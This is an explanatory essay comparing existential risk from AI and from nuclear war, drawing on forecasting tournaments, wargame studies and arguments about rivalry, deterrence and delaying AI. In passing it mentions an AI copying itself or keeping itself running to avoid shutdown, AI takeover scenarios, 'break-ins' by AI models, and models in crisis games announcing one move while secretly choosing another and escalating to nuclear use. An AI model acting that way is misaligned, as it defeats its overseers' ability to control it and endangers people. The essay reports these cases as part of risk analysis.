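Ord's estimates for AI and nuclear war are further apart, partly because he was estimating existential catastrophe rather than extinction, so his AI figure includes takeovers that people survive. The broader definition should also raise his nuclear figure, but he evidently thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause a permanent collapse.

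Ord put the total risk for the century at about one in six, with AI accounting for most of it. As ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, that is close to the 2008 survey's total of 19 percent, but both rest on subjective judgement. Ord meant his figures to show only the right order of magnitude. The ranking would hold even if they were quite far off, though. If Ord's estimates were ten times too high for AI and ten times too low for nuclear war, the two risks would be equal.

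### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts in various fields. (The institute's post on AI swaps these two numbers, but there can't have been only 80 superforecasters, since 88 answered the AI questions.) According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

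The superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone. They then joined separate online groups, one type to a group, before the two types debated each other. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy.

It is hard to reward accuracy on questions with a 2100 deadline, because forecasters can't wait that long to be paid and couldn't collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. For questions with deadlines after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted the others' answers best scored highest. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at this also forecast well over short periods. It is unknown whether the method works over eighty years, and *Improving judgments of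 existential risk*, a paper proposing it, acknowledges that the gains may be limited to a planning horizon of one to five years.

The superforecasters and AI experts with the best scores were less worried about AI. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median chance of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all AI experts, but this top fifth was only five people. The institute gives a reason for caution: superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The scores may therefore partly reflect how well people know their peers.

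In the table, the experts' AI figures come from about 30 AI specialists and their nuclear figures from 13 nuclear specialists, so the expert rows don't show how any one group compared the two dangers. But the superforecasters answered both sets of questions.

The organisers had hoped that argument would bring the two camps together, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They suspect that people looked for evidence confirming what they already believed because they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. They also found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried everybody else was.

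Some participants gave more ordinary explanations. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalled hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth.

### A tenth of humanity or all of it

Dividing the extinction forecasts by the catastrophe forecasts gives a rough idea of how survivable each group thought each danger was. For superforecasters, about 18 percent of AI catastrophes would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, compared with about 2 percent of nuclear ones. For experts, the figures are 25 and 7 percent. These are ratios of medians, so they may not match any individual's view. They fit the argument of the last few sections that a nuclear catastrophe is about as likely as an AI catastrophe,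 or likelier, but much less likely to cause extinction.

The teams gave the familiar reasons why a nuclear war would leave survivors. On AI, the sceptics argued that hunting down millions of remote people would take a lot of resources and bring little benefit, and that an AI might look for resources in space instead. Others answered that AI systems might kill people without hunting them, by cooling the Earth to suit themselves or by fighting each other and killing people in the process.

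Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at about 1 in 1,350, and nuclear experts put it at about 1 in 180. Even these figures look high. The superforecasters' estimate is about 13 times the top of the more defensible range for extinction from nuclear winter, which is 1 in 18,000 per century. Grilo, who calculated a far smaller risk, also thinks the superforecasters overestimated it. If they did, the risk of extinction from AI should be more than five times the risk from nuclear war.

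But the extinction question leaves out permanent collapse, the outcome that matters most to people who rank war as the greater risk. Suppose every nuclear catastrophe in the superforecasters' 4 percent caused civilisation to collapse, and survivors failed to recover 5 percent of the time, the most that MacAskill's estimate allows. That would add about 0.2 percentage points to the nuclear risk, for a total of 0.27 percent, not far below AI's 0.38. The nuclear total would exceed AI's if survivors failed to recover more than about 8 percent of the time. With the experts' figures, that threshold is about a third.

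This adjustment overstates the existential risk from war relative to AI, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity wouldn't always end civilisation, and the AI figure leaves out takeovers in which people survive. Still, it shows that the extinction figures alone aren't enough to rank the two existential risks.

The gap between the two risks also depends on the time horizon. In 2022, superforecasters thought a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity was 50 times as likely to come from nuclear war as from AI by 2030 (0.5 percent against 0.01 percent), but only about twice as likely by 2100.

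They nevertheless wanted more effort to go into AI. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. When it asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear risk first. They seem to have considered AI the smaller catastrophic risk but the more underfunded one.

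### What they got wrong by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts, and the largest surprises were in AI.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
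| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. Rapid progress in language models explains all four results, so the forecasters made one large mistake rather than four separate ones.

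Participants were too optimistic about some new technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

This doesn't show that they underestimated the danger by a similar amount, because an AI can win a gold medal in mathematics without harming anybody. Across all 38 questions, the institute found practically no correlation between how accurate people were and how much long-run risk they saw, so the results don't show which camp is right. They do remove one reason for preferring the superforecasters' numbers, since superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other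 that current trends would continue.

The error matters more for people whose low estimate of AI risk depended on slow progress. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. Yet the superforecasters had given AGI by 2070 only a 13 percent chance.

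Someone who shares the forecasters' view of how dangerous AGI would be, but now thinks it almost certain by 2070, should therefore use something like their 1 percent estimate, which is about 13 times their nuclear estimate rather than three times. This is an inference from a survey whose forecasts were last updated in October 2022, and some forecasters may have since changed their minds about the danger too. They also gave a 1 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which already looks too low. The experts gave 9 percent.

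### Eleven worriers and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were concerned about AI and eleven were sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes their eight weeks of reading, written argument and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

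The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 percent at the start to 20 percent at the end. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

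So anonymous usernames and slow replies can't be the main reason people failed to agree in 2022. Misunderstanding can't be the main reason either, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

The institute asked both groups to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

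The METR question is still useful because the sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments with many steps but were willing to be persuaded by demonstrations. The 2026 break-ins by AI models are partial demonstrations. A model that kept itself running while people tried to shut it down would be a much better demonstration.

Despite the gap between their headline numbers, the two groups made some similar forecasts. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within the next thousand years. They disagreed about timing, with the median concerned participant expecting AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045 and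 the median sceptic expecting this in 2450.

This difference reflected where the two groups started. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the extinction of mammoths and other large mammals after a more intelligent species reached their continents. Both starting points have some merit, but the sceptics' date of 2450 is hard to understand. They accepted that machines will probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking this century, so they need to explain why people would stay in charge for another 350 years. Some suggested that physical abilities would matter and that a long tail of tasks would still need humans. This might explain a delay of decades, but it seems unlikely to explain one of centuries.

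The definition also contributed to the gap between the two estimates. The institute counted extinction, or a collapse in which, for a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. An AI takeover that left a billion people in comfortable captivity wouldn't count. One commenter who largely shared the concerned group's view thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind.

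The sceptics didn't think their low estimates were a reason to relax. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them said.

### Counting lost years of health

In October 2026, a 35-member commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* used a different measure. According to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, it estimated how many years of healthy life people could lose to each of many threats through illness, disability and early death. The commission compared plausible best and worst scenarios from 2025 to 2100, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*.

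The commission sorted hundreds of threats into four levels and placed only two in the top level, for threats that could lead to extinction by 2100. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100* quotes the report as naming these two as nuclear conflict with nuclear famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to develop bioweapons. Conventional war is one of 15 threats on the level below, alongside air pollution, smoking and climate change. This ranking fits the earlier evidence that a war without nuclear or biological weapons would be unlikely to kill everyone.

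The commission estimated that malicious AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion healthy years of life by 2100, roughly the same as obesity or natural pandemics. That is about 15 months for each person now alive. The obesity estimate is based on far more data, since there has never been a malicious AI attack on a global scale.

The comparison with obesity also shows why people who care about the long-term future use a different measure. If everyone died in 2075, the commission would count something like 250 billion years of life lost by 2100 and nothing after that. Obesity could take away billions of healthy years, but it would score practically zero on Ord's scale because it won't prevent anyone from being born in the year 3000.

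The study reaches no conclusion on whether war or AI is worse. According to an accompanying editorial, its aim was to prompt action, not to rank the threats. The forecasters who worked with the commission disagreed widely about AI, as they had in 2022.

### Can anyone put a number on this?

Economists since Frank Knight have distinguished risk from uncertainty. Risk applies when past cases show how often something happens, as in a casino, and uncertainty applies when there are no such cases. On this view, the chance of human extinction is uncertain, and an estimate such as 3 percent gives a false impression of precision.

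The forecasters' numbers seem to measure how confident people are, rather than anything that has been counted. This is more true of AI than of nuclear war, since people have lived with nuclear weapons for eighty years. But the dangers still have to be compared, even without numbers. A government deciding how much to spend on each is acting on some view of their relative size, and if it writes that view down, others can at least criticise it.

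The people who answer may also be unusual. A recruiting post, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, appeared on the EA Forum, where existential risk is often discussed. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Dropout was also higher among the experts, at 51 percent compared with 19 percent. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are probably more open to strange ideas than their colleagues.

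This could well have raised the AI estimates. It explains the nuclear estimates less well, because the nuclear experts' estimate of 0.55 percent was more than five times that of Ord, a founder of effective altruism.

Surveys of the wider AI field are less affected by this problem, and many of their respondents are worried too. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave advanced AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing extinction or something equally bad. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. This could be because learning about AI safety makes people worry or because people who are already worried choose to learn about it, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

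The way a question is asked can change the answers enormously. The institute put its nuclear questions to 478 members of the public, whose median answers were a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 2 percent chance of extinction by 2100. Their extinction figure was 27 times the superforecasters'. In a test of wording, people who gave extinction risks as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. Someone who means "possible but very unlikely" may write 1 percent in one format and 1 in 100 million in the other. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be much less susceptible, which is plausible. But even if the effect were a thousand times smaller for them, it would still change their answers by a factor of a thousand.

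People may also anchor on famous numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the danger from AI at 10 to 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10 to 25 percent. Both ranges start at Ord's 1 in 10. Anyone who has followed the debate has seen these figures many times, though the three men could have reached similar conclusions independently.

Comparing the two risks removes some of these distortions. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics, which suggests that some people are more pessimistic than others. If pessimism multiplies both estimates by the same amount, their ratio doesn't change. The experts' medians were about eight times the superforecasters' for AI extinction and seven times for nuclear extinction, but in both groups the median for AI was roughly five times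 the median for nuclear weapons.

The 2008 survey found the same ratio, but the later forecasters could have read it, so the three similar answers are weaker evidence than they appear. Individual estimates also vary much more. Those the institute collected range from 0.005 percent to 1.58 percent for nuclear war, a factor of about 300, and from 0.0005 percent to Ord's 10 percent for AI, a factor of 20,000. Differing definitions explain part of this spread. The AI estimates extend both below and above all the nuclear estimates, so most of the disagreement about which risk is larger is disagreement about AI.

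## How do the two risks feed each other?

The forecasters who compared AI with nuclear war estimated each risk separately, but one can lead to the other. If China and the United States fought over who would control the most powerful AI, the deaths would count as war deaths, even though the war would not have happened without AI. Rivalry between countries could also lead to an AI disaster if it pushed a government to rush an unsafe system into service.

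### Five pathways from rivalry to catastrophe

In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh, traced the steps by which rivalry between the United States, China, India and Russia could lead to an existential catastrophe. Clare put the chance of a serious war between them by 2100 at about 35 percent and guessed a probability for most of the later steps.

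| Pathway | Probability of each step |
|---|---|
| Tension without war | No estimate |
| Nuclear war | A large exchange causes a severe nuclear winter: about 5% |
| New weapons, if there is a war | Someone invents them: over 50%. Someone uses them: 30–70%. Their use causes an existential catastrophe: 0.5–25% |
| New weapons, if there is no war | Someone invents them: over 50%. Someone uses them: 5–30%. Their use causes an existential catastrophe: 0.1–15% |
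| Lock-in after a war | A totalitarian state takes over the world: 1%. Its rule is permanent: 1% |
| Second disaster after a war | About 1 in 10,000 |

The total chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 comes to 1 to 2 percent, with more than 99 percent of it from the new weapons. Clare finds it hard to imagine these weapons, but someone horrified by mustard gas in the 1930s couldn't have pictured Hiroshima either. No government would want to use a weapon that kills everyone, but a government that feared defeat might use a weapon it hadn't tested properly.

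The total risk therefore depends almost entirely on how likely an unknown weapon is to cause an existential catastrophe once somebody uses it. If the chance that someone invents such weapons is 60 percent, and the chance that they are used is in the middle of Clare's ranges, the total is about 0.06 percent with the lowest values for that last step and 3.6 percent with the highest, a sixtyfold difference. Clare expects some of the guesses to change by a factor of ten with more research.

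New weapons could also cause a catastrophe in peacetime, so it is misleading to attribute all of this risk to war. Using the midpoint of each range, the total risk is about 1.9 percent. Preventing every great-power war would remove a little more than half of it, leaving 0.8 percent.

The lock-in estimate looks too low. Clare assumes that only one totalitarian world government in a hundred would be permanent, but MacAskill and Assadi's argument about AGI suggests that such a government might last as long as it liked. If half of them were permanent, lock-in would add almost 0.2 percentage points to the total, which is 50 times Clare's figure.

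Clare did not estimate the effect of one pathway, tension between countries, because it was too uncertain overall. Tension can make it harder for countries to cooperate (the United States and Russia reportedly held up a treaty on autonomous weapons) and can push them to develop dangerous technology faster. It might also reduce risk, by encouraging investment in defences or by making countries try different policies, so that they don't all make the same mistake. In the invented example from the first section, rivalry added one percentage point to the risk from AI. If the real effect were that large, this pathway would matter about as much as all the others combined.

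Several academics whom Clare consulted "kind of hated" the model. They complained that it probably lacks feedback loops, such as the one in which new weapons can change the level of tension, which affects how fast countries develop more weapons. A model whose arrows all point one way can't capture how such a loop multiplies spending. Suppose one country spends an extra $10 billion on military AI, and each side then responds to the other's latest increase with one half as large. Together they would spend an extra $20 billion. If each response were 90 percent as large as the last increase, the total would be $100 billion.

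The academics also missed rogue states and regional disputes, such as those in the Balkans before 1914. Clare left these out partly for practical reasons. A commenter suggested that a state might build a weapon able to destroy the world because the threat to use it would deter attacks. The easiest way to make such a threat believable is to set up a system that would carry it out.

### Would a state go to war to stop a rival's AI?

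The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states fight when some peaceful deal would usually leave both sides better off. One reason he gave is that a state growing stronger can't guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance of winning.

Advanced AI could create an extreme version of this problem. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider whether a state would attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through superintelligence, and they give several reasons to doubt it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing the rival's data centres would be extremely dangerous, because the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Neither country seems likely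 to start a war over research that looks harmless.

But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. The first reason for doubt also weakens as AI achieves more. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins, though he may not have meant superintelligence.

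This creates a problem for people who warn about AI. As Rendall and colleagues observe, complacent leaders are more likely to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI, but less likely to start a preventive war. If campaigners convince a government that superintelligence is coming soon and will be all-powerful, that government may handle its own AI more carefully but also become more inclined to attack another country's.

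Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Its status was already a possible cause of war between China and the United States before AI made those chips so valuable.

### Could AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

Deterrence depends on second-strike forces, weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. Submarines are especially important because they are hard to find. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi discusses the worry that AI could make them easy to find.

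Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and its enemy has a 50 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 99.9 percent. Even if AI raised the enemy's chance to 95 percent per submarine, the chance that at least one survives would still be 40 percent, and one submarine can destroy many cities. An attacker would therefore need almost perfect success. But the outcomes might not be independent, because a new method that found one submarine might find them all.

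Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. He may well be right, and AI might also help to hide nuclear forces. But even if a country's deterrent were secure, its leaders might launch early in a crisis if they feared losing it.

Such fears would be hard to dispel, because inspectors can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Two countries could each believe that their AI gave them the advantage, and both go to war expecting to win. One of them might already have lost control of some of its systems to a cyberattack without knowing it.

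An obvious precaution is to let only humans decide to launch nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that they will do this. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every state would keep its word in a crisis. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Dead Hand, to order retaliation if its leaders were dead, and a weak state that was falling further behind might want something similar.

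Public concern has focused on this kind of automation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* connects this concern with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' decision to set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. But AI could also influence nuclear decisions that humans make.

### When leaders take advice from AI

*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current AI systems could help cause a war by overwhelming leaders with information and worsening their existing weaknesses of judgement. One such weakness is "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims.

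Slovic and Lin describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops. 31.6 percent preferred the strike to continuing the ground war when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6 percent did when it would kill 2 million. Participants then saw both strikes side by side, and support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent. But support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent, apparently because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

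The casualty figures in the experiment were clear, so more accurate information from AI wouldn't necessarily lead to better decisions. An AI system might correctly report that an enemy's missile launchers were moving, and a frightened official might still draw the wrong conclusion. The experiment is good evidence of the weakness, but it didn't involve AI, and its participants were members of the public answering a survey, not presidents with advisers. The claim that AI makes the weakness worse still rests mostly on argument.

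Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested what language models choose in nuclear crises by having three models play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

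| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. Gemini chose it deliberately once. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When a player took a nuclear step, including a threat, its opponent backed down only 25 percent of the time.

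GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it very cautious.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much more reassuring results. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked each to recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. They used real countries as the decision-makers, sometimes added sentences about a threat to the state's survival, and asked every question five times. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude, in a slightly newer version than the one Payne tested, never recommended it.

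Part of the difference comes from repetition. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. The rest probably comes from the design of the games. Payne's players faced opponents who kept escalating, in scenarios where they could lose their allies or their regime by backing down, and every game had a winner. The games show that models can escalate under pressure, but the results are a poor guide to how often a model advising a real government would recommend a nuclear strike.

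The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found may be a bigger practical problem. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some runs but not on others, so an official who asked twice could get opposite advice. The models also recommended nuclear threats fairly often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

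Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with these. Payne cites an earlier simulated crisis between the United States and China in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts. But about three in ten of the Americans in the Iran experiment chose to destroy a city, so keeping a human in charge does not guarantee restraint.

AI might also make war less likely. It could help to verify arms control agreements, correct leaders' misperceptions, and create enough wealth that countries had less to fight over. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that, before looking at the details, one might think rapid AI progress equally likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold or to raise it tenfold. On those odds, the average risk would rise about fivefold. The nuclear experts' forecast of a war that kills at least 10 million people is equivalent to about 0.25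 percent a year. A tenfold cut would make that 0.025 percent and a tenfold rise 2.5 percent, which average about 1.3 percent.

### How rivalry makes AI more dangerous

Building advanced AI without worrying about safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A country desperate to build it first therefore has less time for safety research and a reason to move people and money away from that research. Rivals are also less willing to share what they learn about controlling AI, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, add that an "AI cold war" could make fighting more likely and draw resources away from other existential risks, even if nobody builds AGI.

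More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will be reckless. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If ten projects could build a dangerous system and each had an independent 5 percent chance of going ahead without proper precautions, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 percent.

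Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that the United States should race to build a large lead, because it could then slow down and make its systems safe. This could work in principle, since a country two years ahead can spend a year on safety and still win. But the plan requires the leader to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. It also requires China not to attack or speed up its own work as the gap widens.

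China may not be racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no obvious sign of it in what China says or does in public. They also think the United States has been inconsistent, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. They fear that American talk of a race could start one.

Even bitter rivals have some reason to cooperate, because no country benefits if another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for controlling AI in the same way. This seems promising for methods that only make AI safer, but many techniques that make a system do what its owner wants also make it more useful to an army.

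An actual war could have the opposite effect from rivalry and delay advanced AI. If fighting destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, AI companies would find it much harder to expand, and replacing the factories would take years. But chips already in data centres would keep working, and a government at war might seize them for its own projects. Better algorithms would also gradually reduce the number of chips needed.

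A delay would make AI safer only if people used the time well. Five extra years of peaceful research might help a lot, but if each side's military spent that time developing AI in secret, convinced that defeat meant destruction, the result could be more dangerous than AI built without the delay.

### Is it worth risking nuclear war to stop dangerous AI?

People who fear AI most and people who fear war most can agree that rivalry is bad, but they disagree sharply about whether to use force against a country that builds dangerous AI.

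In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* proposes that governments track all specialised AI chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Yudkowsky wanted governments to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce large training runs.

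Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than a nuclear war that his proposals might cause. Yudkowsky later explained that the strikes he proposed would use conventional weapons, and that he was so explicit in order to stop a country like Russia from wrongly assuming that the allies would back down. That makes the proposal less extreme than the headline, but it still involves bombing a country that might have nuclear weapons.

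Whether to support enforcing the ban depends heavily on how bad a nuclear war would be compared with an AI takeover. Suppose that enforcement adds one percentage point to the chance of a full-scale nuclear war. In the worst case that Xia and colleagues modelled, such a war kills about 84 percent of people. Someone who cares only about people alive today should support the ban only if it lowers the chance of AI causing extinction by more than 0.84 percentage points. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, and thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that survivors would fail to recover, should support it if it lowers that chance of extinction by more than 0.05 points.

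So Yudkowsky's position is less reckless than it sounds if one thinks AI risk is high and is confident of recovery, but it depends on both assumptions. If a collapse is a third to three-quarters as bad as extinction, as Arepo's model implies with a friction of 4, the ban has to reduce AI risk by 0.33 to 0.75 points to be worthwhile.

The calculation also becomes less favourable the longer the ban lasts. If enforcement adds 0.5 percent a year to the risk of nuclear war, the added risk reaches about 22 percent after 50 years. The person who is confident of recovery would then need the ban to reduce AI risk by 1.1 percentage points, which is still plausible. The person who counts only the living would need a reduction of nearly 19 points, which is more than many people's estimate of the entire risk. Better algorithms would also make smaller data centres dangerous, so Yudkowsky's limit on computing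 power would have to keep falling, which would increase the number of sites to inspect and perhaps bomb.

Two years later, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a different way threats could hold back AI. They argue that the major powers may soon deter each other from trying to dominate the world through AI, because each could sabotage the others' most dangerous projects, for example with cyberattacks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may arise anyway and suggesting how to keep it stable, rather than calling for attacks.

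Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has an advantage over a ban enforced by airstrikes, because a cyberattack that ruins a training run is much less likely to start a war than a bomb. But it relies on each side knowing what the other is doing. Everyone can tell when a nuclear weapon has exploded, while a project on the verge of superintelligence may look much like any other large data centre. Suppose that one suspicious project in twenty is that close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies judge 90 percent of projects correctly. About two-thirds of the projects they flagged would be harmless, and sabotaging those would anger a nuclear power without averting any threat.

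Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of the three researchers who later warned of the triple risk, accept in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that this kind of deterrence could be useful because it would slow both sides down. They don't expect it to stop AI progress permanently, and they warn that it could lead to military escalation. They worry most about AI projects becoming very hard to hack or sabotage. Each country has good reason to protect its data centres, if only to stop spies from stealing its models. But if both countries succeeded, a missile attack would be the only threat left to deter a dangerous project.

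## Does the danger of war argue for building advanced AI sooner or later?

Macias, who ranks war as the greater danger, wants advanced AI built as fast as possible because a superhuman AI might end war. If that is right, delay prolongs the risk of war. But delay also gives researchers more time to make AI safe, which matters more if AI is the main danger. Whether someone wants AI to advance faster or slower can therefore depend on which risk they rank higher.

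### Risks that build up and risks that come once

Nick Bostrom drew the distinction behind this dispute in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk adds up for as long as a situation lasts. A transition risk, which Bostrom called a "step risk", comes from passing from one situation to another. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk, because if nobody can deflect them, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. State risks are therefore a reason to leave a dangerous situation quickly. A dangerous transition gives no similar general reason to hurry or postpone it, because the risk depends mostly on how people carry it out.

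Living with nuclear arsenals is mainly a state risk, and building the first superintelligence is mainly a transition risk. The division isn't exact, because the arrival of AI could trigger a war, and AI could also become a state risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) suggests that the worst case may be one in which computers are so cheap and powerful that anyone could create a superintelligence at home.

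### When is another year worth waiting for?

The basic rule is to wait another year if:

fall in AI risk from a year of safety work > existential risk from everything else during that year

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century, or 0.001 percent a year. His figures for climate change, other environmental damage, pandemics and natural disasters bring the total state risk to about 0.003 percent a year. On these numbers, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. Even a delay of 1,000 years would add only about 3 percentage points of state risk.

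The one-point annual fall is the weakest number here. Nobody has measured it, and it amounts to assuming that alignment would take about 50 years to solve.

The rule also needs a correction, because a war does less damage to the future if AI was going to ruin it anyway. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) accounts for this. If a year's work lowers AI risk from 50 to 49 percent, the chance of success rises from 50 to 51 percent, a relative gain of 2 percent. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as the other risks stay below about 2 percent a year, rather than 1 percent.

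Binder also considers what happens if AI risk shrinks by a constant fraction each year, so that waiting gains less and less. The best time to build is when:

AI risk = *w* / (*k* + *w*)

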